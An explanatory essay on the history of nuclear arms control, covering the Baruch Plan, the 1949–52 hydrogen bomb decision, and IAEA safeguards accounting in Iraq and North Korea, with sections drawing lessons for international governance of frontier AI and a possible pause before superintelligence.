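Even with a fairer sequence, the plan would have faced a problem that Zaidi and Dafoe consider fundamental. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. The Soviets had good reason to fear this. Several American generals favoured a preventive war in the late 1940s, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed.

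Stalin may have been unwilling to accept any plan. He committed fully to building a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima, and his spies had already obtained much of the information the Americans were offering to release in stages. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. This is strong evidence that Stalin would have rejected any plan, but Gromyko added that Stalin expected Truman to keep his own weapons. Stalin's refusal therefore depended partly on what he thought the Americans would do, and an American offer to disarm earlier would have tested that belief.

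Another common explanation is that countries did not want to give up sovereignty. The Spectator (1946) noted that every country would have to surrender rights to the Authority. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit, and adds that the loss in arms control is "largely symbolic". The second claim does not fit this case, because foreign inspectors on Soviet soil would have weakened a closed regime and exposed its bomb programme to attack.

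Secrecy hurt the plan mainly by misleading officials in Washington. Groves usually said that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb, whereas Bush and the chemist James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four. Groves's confidence rested partly on an effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, and because that effort was secret, few people could challenge him. Officials who expected a monopoly lasting decades had little reason to negotiate it away. They also overestimated the American arsenal. One war plan from January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the country had about seven at the end of that year. But better information would not necessarily have led to a deal. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that credible news of Soviet progress could instead have strengthened the case for attacking first.

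Domestic politics hardened the American position. About 70 percent of Americans polled in September 1945 did not want to share the "secret" of the bomb, although 90 percent thought the United States could not keep it for long. News of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 turned more people against cooperation. The scientists who supported international control spent much of that year lobbying instead over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy at home. All this helps explain why Baruch's plan was harsher than Lilienthal's, but Stalin would probably have refused Lilienthal's as well.

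### Was anyone sincere?

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Truman had lost interest as relations with Moscow worsened. Baruch and his team preferred no deal to further concessions because they thought failure would leave the United States dominant for decades. They also wanted the public to blame the Soviets. One historian has suggested that Baruch designed his plan as a propaganda ploy, though this is a minority view. Historians think the Soviet government never expected Washington to accept the Gromyko Plan and proposed it to embarrass the Americans, and perhaps to learn about their nuclear programme.

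The consultants seem to have believed that their plan could work, and Acheson's committee called it "a definitely hopeful approach". But that committee included Groves, who opposed giving up the bomb unless the world could enforce a ban on war. The plan therefore had the support of people who wanted it to succeed and people who expected it to fail, and the second group had more influence over what happened next. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that supporters of international control need hard-headed officials on their side, but that those officials may withdraw their support as soon as circumstances change. They also suggest looking to officials who are about to leave office, because Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, made his strongest appeal for cooperation just before he retired, when he had little to lose.

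They conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. Clearer policy and better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Success would have required a much larger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945, equal military strength on both sides or far greater fear of an arms race.

Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the result. They advise readers to learn from how people formed beliefs and made decisions, and to put less weight on the outcome. This advice is in slight tension with their verdict, which is itself a judgement about the outcome. Their evidence is also much better for Washington than for Moscow. The history is therefore good evidence that an unequal sequence of steps makes a rival suspicious, but much weaker evidence that a fair sequence would fail.

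### Would an AI version freeze one country's lead?

Some researchers want to revive the 1946 idea of international control for AI. Of those in Hatz's review, Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) go furthest. They argue that new technologies may need institutions similar in scope to the one proposed in the Acheson-Lilienthal report, but admit that such institutions would greatly reduce national sovereignty and have no modern precedent. The Soviet objection to the Baruch Plan suggests testing any such plan by whether, at each stage, the leading country gives up its advantage or only its rivals give up their chance of catching up.

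Suppose an international agency became the only body allowed to train frontier models. If everyone else stopped training on the first day and the leading country kept using its existing models, it would keep its lead, just as the United States would have kept its lead during the early stages of Baruch's plan. The agency could require the leading country to hand over its models first, but the company that built them could keep a copy of the weights, and rivals could not easily find out.

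Because models can be copied, the agency could also make a more generous offer by giving every member the leader's best model. That would remove much of the lead at once, so the leader would have a stronger reason to refuse than Truman had. Acheson's committee estimated that its first disclosures would save a well-equipped country at most one of the five years it needed to build a bomb, whereas a country given a trained model's weights could skip the training altogether.

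The warning sign would be harder to reproduce for AI. In 1946 there was almost no civilian nuclear industry, so an international authority could in principle have taken over the field near its beginning. Data centres already do much ordinary commercial work. A national data centre would count as a violation only if the agency owned all the large ones, which would mean taking over much of the computing business. Otherwise the agency would have to inspect how people use their machines, which the consultants of 1946 were trying to avoid.

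A joint laboratory would be less drastic. Some proposals model it on CERN, the European particle-physics organisation near Geneva. A laboratory that was open to all the leading AI powers and shared its results would not preserve anyone's lead, but it would not stop a race either, because members could keep their best work at home. If only one group of allies could join, pooling their talent and chips would probably widen the gap with everyone else. The laboratory's membership would therefore matter more than its resemblance to CERN, whose members share research with little direct military value.

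"Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that Hatz also reviews, would create a club of countries that regulate their own frontier AI and share its benefits widely. Members would also jointly restrict non-members' access to supplies such as advanced chips, to preserve their lead. A rival might still accept this if it could join on equal terms and the benefits were large enough. Most countries without nuclear weapons later accepted an unequal arrangement in the NPT, so a frozen lead does not always prevent agreement. But Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whose work Hatz discusses, argue that the NPT became possible only after the two superpowers could destroy each other. By then the Soviet Union had caught up, and the treaty froze the position of other countries. If AI follows the same pattern, the leading powers may agree only once the race between them is close to even, when much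 of the danger the agreement was meant to prevent may already have arrived.

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post written with superintelligence in mind, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The creation of the IAEA in 1957 supports the idea that governments will agree more readily to partial enforcement. It gives less reason to expect that such an agreement will achieve much, because neither superpower had to give up any weapons to join.

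## Should fission weapons have been controlled before the hydrogen bomb was built?

Truman told the public on 23 September 1949 that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Talks on international control had already stalled, and now the American monopoly was over. Within weeks a small group of American scientists and officials was arguing in secret over whether to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb, the "Super". They expected it to release up to a thousand times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb, although nobody yet knew how to build one.

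The opponents of the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, wanted the government to build more fission weapons instead. Their case was narrower than the modern form of the mastery argument suggests, because they did not ask the government to bring fission weapons under control first.

### The committee's advice

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran American nuclear work, put the question to its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and eight of its nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October. Their report recommended studies of how to produce more bomb material and more work on battlefield atomic weapons (General Advisory Committee, 1949). It also favoured "boosted" bombs, in which a little fusion fuel makes a fission explosion more efficient. So the members accepted fusion research and objected only to one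 weapon that would use it.

In October 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing the Super, a hydrogen bomb, within five years. Calculations could not settle whether a design would work, so someone would have to build and test one. Once a fission bomb could ignite the fusion fuel, the weapon's explosive power would have no upper limit, because designers could keep adding deuterium, the main fuel, which was cheap.

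The majority of the committee expected the Super to release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb but to devastate only 20 to 100 times the area. The gap comes from geometry. A blast spreads through a volume, so the distance at which it destroys buildings grows roughly with the cube root of its energy, and the area grows with the square of that distance:

area destroyed ∝ (energy released)^(2/3)

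A thousandfold increase in energy therefore gives a hundredfold increase in area, which is relevant to whether large fission bombs could have been used instead of the Super.

All eight members agreed that it would be wrong to start an all-out programme at that moment, but they differed over how firmly to renounce the weapon. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote that nobody should ever produce it. Because it was meant to devastate a vast area, using it would mean slaughtering civilians, and they thought this danger outweighed any military gain. They argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from trying to build a Super, and that if the Soviets used one, the United States could strike back about as hard with its stock of atomic bombs. By holding back, the United States might set an example that limited how destructive war became.

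Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the weapon in stronger terms, as "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their policy was more conditional. They wanted the president to call the Super wrong and invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. The pledge would need no inspectors on Soviet soil, because instruments elsewhere would probably detect a test. Fermi told a security hearing in 1954 that he had wanted "to outlaw the thing before it was born" (reprinted in Polenberg, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, 2002).

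That hearing examined Oppenheimer's loyalty, and his opposition to the Super counted against him. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he testified that the committee's opposition had not been "unqualified and permanent". Under questioning, he conceded that the statement he signed opposed the programme itself, not just a rushed version of it.

### The case for building it

The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez wanted a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. So did Lewis Strauss, one of the AEC's five commissioners, and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. The two camps were less fixed than they later seemed, though Teller was the most consistent. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that Lawrence had opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral grounds in late 1945. Fermi had supported it during the war,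 opposed it in 1945, and urged work on it again from 1947 until October 1949.

In a 1945 letter to Fermi, Teller had written that if the hydrogen bomb was possible, Americans could only delay it by some years, and that international control would be more stable if people knew the full extent of the problem they had to solve. This goes directly against the mastery argument, because it implies that rules written before the most dangerous form of a technology exists may address the wrong danger. It is a fair objection to designing a permanent control system too early, but it has less force against Fermi and Rabi's pledge, which required countries to know only what they were agreeing not to build.

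Strauss, in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), started from the principle that the United States must be as well armed as any possible enemy. The Soviets had the skill to build a hydrogen bomb and might have started years earlier, and he did not expect "a government of atheists" to hold back on moral grounds. If the United States renounced the weapon, the Soviet Union could become the only country that had it. Strauss also thought that announcing restraint could backfire. The Soviets would not believe the announcement, and if the United States changed its mind during a crisis, they might see that as a sign of hostile intent.

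McMahon made the fullest military case for the Super in a letter to President Truman (1949). He argued that its opponents contradicted themselves. If atomic bombs could do the same work, there was no reason to object to the Super in particular, and if it was far more destructive, its military role would be decisive. By his figures, a Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles would do the work of 143 atomic bombs. An attacker could use a few Supers on the largest industrial areas, freeing hundreds of atomic bombs to hit airfields and naval bases. The victim might then have little left to retaliate with. This was a serious reply to the committee, whose case for waiting depended on American bombers surviving to retaliate.

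He saw no moral difference between one large explosion and many small ones that did the same damage, and he cited the wartime bombing of Hamburg and Tokyo. He dismissed Fermi and Rabi's proposal as a "mere paper pledge". A single atomic bomb made in secret could trigger a Super, so he thought the Super made strict inspection of atomic weapons even more necessary.

McMahon's charge of contradiction is weaker than it looks. A weapon can be far more dangerous to humanity without adding much to one country's defence. The Soviet Union had only two or three cities large enough to need a Super. By McMahon's own account, Moscow covered about 120 square miles, while America's dense cities were ideal targets. Lilienthal (1949), by then the AEC's chairman, estimated in a memorandum to Truman on behalf of all five commissioners that Supers might not let the United States destroy a much larger total area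 by 1956 than more fission bombs would. McMahon's fear of a first strike is harder to answer, but American Supers kept on the same airfields would have been just as exposed.

His point about triggers connects the two weapons more closely than the mastery argument usually does, because full control of fission weapons would have controlled hydrogen bombs too. But the attempt at full control had failed by 1949, so the practical question was whether the two governments could limit the Super on its own.

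### Truman's decision

Lilienthal and two other commissioners advised Truman against developing the Super "at this time", while Strauss and Gordon Dean disagreed. The memorandum shows that the two sides were closer than their later quarrel suggests. Dean and Strauss proposed secretly approaching Moscow about controlling weapons of mass destruction, then developing the Super if that failed. Henry Smyth, who sided with Lilienthal, also wanted new negotiations. He thought a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead.

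Neither approach to Moscow took place. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, gave the fullest explanation in The New York Review of Books (1982). Truman asked Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, and Dean Acheson, by then Secretary of State, to advise him. Acheson consulted Oppenheimer and Conant but could not see why they expected Stalin to follow an American example. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not, and by 19 January Truman agreed.

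The three advisers brought Truman their recommendation on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the hydrogen bomb. When everyone nodded, he said that the United States had no choice.

In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman said that the AEC would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. The mastery argument recommends the opposite order, with control in place before work on the hydrogen bomb goes ahead. In March Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort on the hydrogen bomb.

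Officially, the first step was only to find out whether the weapon would work. But Acheson had removed a paragraph that would have deferred the decision on development, and he knew that a successful test would probably lead straight to production. The advisers' own paper raised the question of whether a programme to determine feasibility "prejudges the more fundamental decisions", which in practice it did. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's review of American strategy that Truman ordered on the same day, quotes that question.

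Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given, racing ahead or renouncing the weapon unilaterally, but he objects that nobody offered Truman a third. The United States and the Soviet Union could have agreed not to test any fusion explosion large enough for outsiders to detect, while both continued theoretical work. This would have answered much of Truman's question about the Russians, because neither side could be sure that it had a hydrogen bomb without testing one. Fermi and Rabi had come close to proposing such a ban, but there is no record that anyone asked them to develop the idea, and secrecy kept it from outside critics who might have developed it. Bundy also suspects that Oppenheimer's disgust with the lobbying for the hydrogen bomb pushed him into flat opposition, when he might have looked for a compromise.

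Bundy admits that Stalin might have refused and that some of his proposal relies on hindsight. But he shows that Washington never took the simple step of asking.

### The attempt to postpone the first test

In the spring of 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found an arrangement in which a small fission explosion could ignite a fusion explosion of any size, as the physicist Herbert York recounts in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). Oppenheimer later testified that he doubted the committee's report would have had the same tone if its members had known in 1949 what they knew by early 1951. He had opposed the bomb partly on moral grounds, which the new design did not change, and partly because he had doubts about the earlier design.

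Early in 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had overseen wartime research, became convinced that the first full test of a hydrogen bomb would end any chance of blocking such weapons. He privately pressed Acheson to delay it. A State Department panel on disarmament, which Oppenheimer chaired and Bush sat on, also argued for postponing the test and seeking an agreement with Moscow not to test hydrogen bombs.

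Acheson would not try to stop a programme with so much technical success and political support. He believed nobody could have stopped it, and Bundy thinks he was almost surely right. The Defense Department had grown more insistent as the research advanced. In a memorandum published by the State Department, it described about 100 deliverable hydrogen bombs as a military asset of the greatest importance and said it would be "disastrous" if the Soviets had them first. Nobody asked Truman to delay the test to seek a ban. He rejected a separate suggestion to wait until after the presidential election as letting politics interfere with national security.

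The test, called Mike, took place in the Pacific on 1 November 1952, three days before the election. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Official History of the USAEC 1950-60*, Truman asked Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, to inform the winner, Dwight Eisenhower. Eisenhower therefore learned of the first hydrogen explosion too late to prevent it.

Bush had a stronger technical case than Fermi and Rabi because the weapon was no longer speculative by 1952, but he had less chance of success because the same progress had given the programme more supporters. A proposal to ban a technology before it exists has to come after officials take the danger seriously and before they have invested too much to stop. In this case, that period lasted about two years.

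### What would waiting have cost?

In his article, York asks what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice and the Soviets had gone ahead anyway. The answer depends on five explosions. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and a megaton is 1,000 kilotons.

| Date | Country | Test | Energy | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons | Small fission explosion ignites a large fusion one |
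| November 1952 | United States | King | 500 kilotons | Fission only |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Joe 4" | A few hundred kilotons | Large fission explosion burns a little fusion fuel |
| March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | Like Mike, but suitable for aircraft |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | First true hydrogen bomb | A few megatons | Probably similar to Mike and Bravo |

York assumes that the United States would have kept improving its fission bombs, detected the Soviet test of August 1953 and started a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. In his worst plausible case, the Soviets still test a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The actual American programme took about 32 months, from the spring of 1950 to the Mike test. At the same pace, a programme started in August 1953 would have led to a similar test in April 1956, five months after the Soviet one.

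York thinks the Americans would probably have been faster, because they would have had better computers and the results of tests on boosted bombs. He therefore puts their first hydrogen explosion between September 1955 and April 1956. A few months either way would have made little difference, since it usually takes years to turn a successful test into a large stock of weapons, and the United States had more capacity to produce them.

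In the case he considers most probable, the Soviets would have taken until 1957 or 1958. Soviet scientists learned from the Mike test that a much better design existed, and the fallout may have given them clues about how that design worked. Without the test, they would have had neither advantage.

Until it caught up, the United States would have relied on King and its smaller atomic bombs. Strauss (1955), by then the AEC's chairman, told Eisenhower that the November explosion had released between 1 and 5 megatons. By the two-thirds rule, a 5-megaton bomb destroys between four and five times the area that King does, and Mike's 10 megatons only about seven times. Several King bombs could have destroyed as large an area as one Soviet hydrogen bomb, though they would have used much more uranium. Large fission bombs would probably have made up for the lack of hydrogen bombs for at least a few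 years.

York's dates are less certain than his general conclusion. Teller and Ulam found their design during the final calculations for George, a 1951 American fusion experiment that the government had added in response to the first Soviet bomb. George might never have happened under the committee's policy. Tests of boosted bombs could have led physicists to the same idea, as York supposes, but nobody can say when.

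Strauss later claimed that Truman had decided just in time, because the first Soviet thermonuclear test came less than a year after Mike. He was counting Joe 4, which used fusion but was probably smaller than King. York counts the 1955 test instead, which puts the American lead at three years. York's count is better for judging the danger, since the military concern was about bombs that fission alone could not match.

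Bundy accepts York's technical argument but disagrees with him about the politics. He writes that no president who had renounced the weapon could have avoided heavy political damage if the Soviets had then appeared to achieve a breakthrough. York's calculation also uses facts that Truman did not have. In 1949 Strauss feared that the Soviets might already be close to success, and the government had just underestimated how quickly they could build an atomic bomb.

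Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and gone ahead with the bomb. Bundy also found no sign of Soviet hesitation, though he had little Soviet evidence. If Sakharov was right, the committee's majority was wrong to hope that the Soviets would follow an American example. His view weakens York's argument less, because both of York's cases already assume that the Soviets ignore American restraint.

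York did think that waiting might have prevented hydrogen bombs, or at least delayed them for a long time, if the key ideas had not arrived until Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were in power. He considered both men more interested in arms limits than Truman and Stalin had been, but he gave this "much less than an even chance". Stalin died in March 1953, four months after Mike, but nobody could have planned around that in 1949. The evidence that the United States could have waited safely is therefore much better than the evidence that waiting would have prevented hydrogen bombs.

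### Castle Bravo

The United States also understood its new weapon less well than it thought. On 1 March 1954, it exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in the Castle Bravo test. The bomb released 15 megatons, but its designers had expected 6, according to the physicist Michael Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026), or 5, according to other accounts.

The hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test used two forms of lithium as fuel. Its designers expected lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion and lithium-7 to do nothing, but lithium-7 turned into tritium, a fusion fuel, far faster than they had thought possible. According to Nielsen, the unexpected fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation and caused many deaths, although the number is disputed. He uses the case to warn that superintelligent AI could speed up the discovery of other dangers that nobody suspects.

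The Ivy Mike test had worked as intended sixteen months before Castle Bravo, but Mike's fuel was liquid deuterium, so the test could not have revealed the designers' error about the lithium in Bravo's fuel.

Bravo is good evidence that experts can misjudge a new technology even after they have made it work, but it is weaker evidence for mastering fission first. The designers lacked a fact about lithium that laboratory measurements might have revealed, but more years of experience with uranium bombs would not have. If the United States had paused before building hydrogen bombs, research on fusion would have done more to prevent this accident than better control of fission weapons.

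### The Bomb, the Super and superintelligence

In *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), part of his essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compares the fission bomb to AGI and the hydrogen bomb to superintelligence. He sees the Hiroshima bomb as a more efficient bombing campaign, because one device did what had taken hundreds of bombers over Tokyo. The hydrogen bomb was a thousand times more powerful and could destroy a whole country. He argues that AGI would similarly be a more efficient version of what people already know, while superintelligence would be far more alien and powerful.

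He expects the second step to come much faster than the seven years between Hiroshima and Mike. Once AI systems can do AI research, a leading company could run the equivalent of about 100 million researchers. He thinks they could fit ten years of algorithmic progress into one year or less, making AI training roughly 100,000 times more efficient. He accepts that a shortage of compute for experiments would slow them down, and that some parts of a researcher's job may be hard to automate. He still expects superintelligence to follow within a year, or a few years at most.

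Aschenbrenner uses the comparison to show how large the second step could be, but does not argue in this chapter for a pause before it. In a footnote, he blames much of the Cold War's danger on governments that replaced atomic bombs with hydrogen bombs without changing their war plans. This supports rethinking plans when a much more powerful technology arrives, which is different from delaying the technology.

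The step from the Bomb to the Super was also less abrupt than Aschenbrenner suggests. A thousand times the energy meant only about a hundred times the area destroyed, and there were intermediate weapons, including boosted bombs, King and a Soviet device that used both fission and fusion. But the 1951 design was a distinct invention, and the Mike test happened on a known date. The equivalent step in AI may be harder to identify, since Aschenbrenner describes the path from AGI to superintelligence as turning the same crank a few more times.

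### What a pause would need

A pause works only if each side can tell when the other has broken it. A ban in 1949 could have allowed all theoretical work and prohibited only hydrogen bomb tests, which instruments in other countries would probably have detected. A company, however, could reach superintelligence inside its own data centres without any event that outsiders would notice. Aschenbrenner also expects progress to be uneven, so a system might far exceed people at programming but still fail at other parts of a researcher's job. Two governments could disagree in good faith about whether such a system broke the pause.

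Large training runs are AI's closest equivalent to nuclear test explosions. Aschenbrenner thinks developers might do only one or two of them during the period of fastest progress, which would give an agreement something definite to prohibit. But he points out that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to finish a run in days instead of months. A limit on compute would then have to fall as algorithms improved, and even a well-chosen limit would depend on whether inspectors could find secret runs.

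The country that pauses must also be able to withstand cheating by its rival. The United States could have in the early 1950s because it had a large stock of fission bombs. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, as Aschenbrenner expects, a stock of ordinary AGI systems might offer no such protection. The rapid jump he forecasts would make this worse, because a five-month lead would matter far more if the whole step from AGI to superintelligence took a year. If progress were slower, or if superintelligence took years to translate into military power, a country that had paused would have more time to notice the cheating and respond.

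York's account suggests a way to reduce that drawback. He assumed that the United States would continue related research during the pause and could therefore restart quickly. An AI agreement could likewise permit work on safety and on existing models, although some of that work would also help developers build stronger ones. The parties could also state in advance what would lead them to end the pause. This would address Strauss's worry that a sudden reversal during a crisis would look like preparation for war.

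The pause would also have needed to achieve something. The committee's majority said only that nobody should demonstrate the Super until world opinion had changed, and it proposed no way to change that opinion. Conant, by Bundy's account, wanted conscription and stronger conventional forces, which might have made America safer but would not have brought hydrogen bombs under control. Smyth's call for new talks came closer to using the time well, though he had no particular agreement in mind.

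For AI, the obvious use of a pause would be to learn whether people can keep AGI systems under control before those systems start designing their successors. Researchers could study how the systems behave when they do unsupervised research, and whether methods for controlling weaker models still work on stronger ones. The Castle Bravo test is a reason to concentrate on whatever would be new about superintelligence, since researchers might learn little about it from controlling present models well. Some of those differences may appear only in more capable systems, so a pause that didn't allow cautious tests of stronger models could leave the most important questions unanswered.

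## How do inspectors tell whether a state is cheating?

Any limit on a dangerous technology depends on catching those who break it. For nuclear weapons, governments eventually built a system close to the one the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had rejected in 1946. Countries own their reactors and enrichment plants, promise not to use them for weapons, and let IAEA inspectors check. The inspectors must determine whether material is missing from known plants and whether the country is hiding others. They are much better at noticing missing material than at finding hidden plants.

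### The bargain behind the inspections

Although they were rivals, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted more countries to have the bomb. They began negotiating in earnest in 1965, and the NPT followed in 1968. It lets the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967. These five must not help anyone else get the bomb. All other members promise never to acquire one and to accept safeguards, which are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts civil nuclear material to weapons.

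In exchange, members get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five agree to negotiate "in good faith" towards ending the arms race and disarming. The treaty sets no deadline for this.

Carl Robichaud co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaking group. In the magazine Asterisk, he compares the early Non-Proliferation Treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". France and China did not join until 1992. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa also stayed out at first, and some of them had active weapons programmes. Robichaud counts 191 signatories now.

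Treaty members may still enrich uranium and extract plutonium if they declare the work and keep the product for peaceful use, and they can leave the treaty with three months' notice.

### From declaration to referral

A country that joins the NPT without nuclear weapons has to declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA and submit the design of every facility that handles it. Inspectors compare each design with the actual building, because they need to know every route by which material could leave.

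The operator keeps accounts of the material, much as a bank does of cash. At the end of each period, usually a year, staff measure everything on the site and compare it with the books. The difference is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

Inspectors check these figures for themselves by counting and weighing items, measuring their radiation, and sending samples to IAEA laboratories. At a plant that handles liquids or powders, the MUF is almost never exactly zero, because some material sticks to the pipes and every measurement has some error.

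The IAEA judges the importance of missing material against a "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The figures allow for material lost during manufacture, but smaller amounts could still be enough for a bomb. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

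Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, though it cannot stop them. If the seal is intact and the camera recorded nothing unusual, inspectors can trust last year's measurement without repeating it. They call this "continuity of knowledge", and if they lose it, they have to measure everything again.

How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly a country could turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and within about a year for low-enriched uranium, which a country would first have to enrich further. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field over the previous year and checked more than 1,400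 facilities and other places, according to Shorouk News' *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية*, an Egyptian newspaper report. About 250,000 significant quantities of material were under safeguards, much of it plutonium still in spent fuel.

If the accounts do not match, or a sample contains something unexpected, the agency asks the country to explain. If the country fails to do so, the case can go to the IAEA's 35-country board of governors. Under the agency's statute, a board that finds non-compliance must report it to the Security Council. But the board has considerable discretion over what counts as a reportable breach, and in practice over how long it waits, as ABP Live's opinion article *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out. The Council can then order sanctions, but only with nine votes in favour and no veto from a permanent member. In 1946 Bernard Baruch wanted to remove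 that veto for atomic violations, but it remains, and any of the five permanent members can still use it to protect a friendly country.

### What the measurements can miss

Suppose a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium from spent fuel in a year, which is roughly what Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to do. If staff can measure the flow to within 1 percent, about the accuracy that the IAEA expects at such plants, the uncertainty is

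0.01 × 8,000 kg = 80 kg

or ten significant quantities. The books could be out by enough plutonium for ten bombs although nobody had taken any.

A thief could take even more than this unnoticed. If the 80 kg is one standard deviation, the usual measure of random error, inspectors can limit false alarms to 5 percent of years without theft by raising the alarm only when the MUF exceeds about 1.65 standard deviations, or 132 kg. For a 95 percent chance of crossing that threshold, the real loss has to be about twice as large, at some 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

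Balancing the accounts every month helps inspectors catch sudden thefts. The plant handles about 667 kg in a month, so the uncertainty falls to 6.7 kg, and by the same test inspectors would probably catch a loss of 22 kg. But someone who took 2 kg a month would have three significant quantities after a year, and no single month would look strange. Adding the months together solves this only if the errors tend to cancel out, which they don't when a badly calibrated instrument makes the same error every time.

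Other measures have to cover the gap. The IAEA puts cameras and radiation detectors along the routes by which stolen plutonium could leave the building, and uses instruments to track how much liquid the tanks hold. Inspectors check large reprocessing plants for hidden pipes during construction and are present whenever the plants run. At enrichment plants, they wipe surfaces with cloths and look for particles of uranium enriched beyond the declared level. None of these measures is as conclusive as a balanced account, but a thief would have to defeat several at once.

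Most nuclear sites are easier to check than this example suggests. An ordinary power reactor uses solid fuel assemblies several metres long, which inspectors can count. The worst uncertainties arise at the few plants that handle plutonium or uranium in bulk, so it makes sense to have as few of these plants as possible.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors visited it regularly in the 1980s without reporting any diversion. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN teams with much wider powers discovered a large secret weapons programme. Iraqi scientists had been trying several ways of enriching uranium, including a method using giant magnets that the United States had used in the Manhattan Project and later dropped as inefficient. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA inspectors had been visiting, but they had checked only the buildings that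 Iraq declared.

The secret work used material and equipment that never appeared in the accounts, so weighing the recorded material more accurately would not have exposed it. A standard safeguards agreement covers all of a country's nuclear material, but in practice inspectors had spent their time confirming what governments told them.

The IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997. A country that accepts it must report even activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts. It must also let inspectors into any building on a nuclear site, sometimes with only two hours' notice, and into other places with a day's notice if the agency has a question to settle there. Inspectors can take dust and soil samples in places where the country denies doing any nuclear work. Enrichment and reprocessing shed microscopic particles that laboratories can identify long afterwards.

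The protocol is voluntary, so a government that plans to cheat can decline to join. According to Asterisk, it applies in about 140 countries. The protocol came 29 years after the NPT. Robichaud finds that delay encouraging because weak early rules grew stronger as governments learned. But it took a nuclear test by India and a secret programme in Iraq before governments strengthened inspections.

### North Korea in 1992

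North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors start work until 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, obtaining about 90 grams. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste and wiped dust from the equipment.

One form of plutonium decays into another element, americium, with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the separation took place. The samples from North Korea pointed to at least three separations. The waste also did not match the plutonium it supposedly came from. North Korea had therefore made more plutonium than it admitted, but the inspectors could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

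American satellite photographs showed two sites where North Korea seemed to be hiding waste that could have settled the matter. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded to inspect them. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it was leaving the NPT. The IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council, which only called on it to cooperate. A deal with the United States froze the known plutonium programme in 1994 but broke down in 2002. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. In September 2026 Grossi told the IAEA's general conference that North Korea's weapons programme was continuing in breach of Security Council resolutions (Diario Libre, *Grossi insta a la comunidad internacional a reafirmar su compromiso*, 2026).

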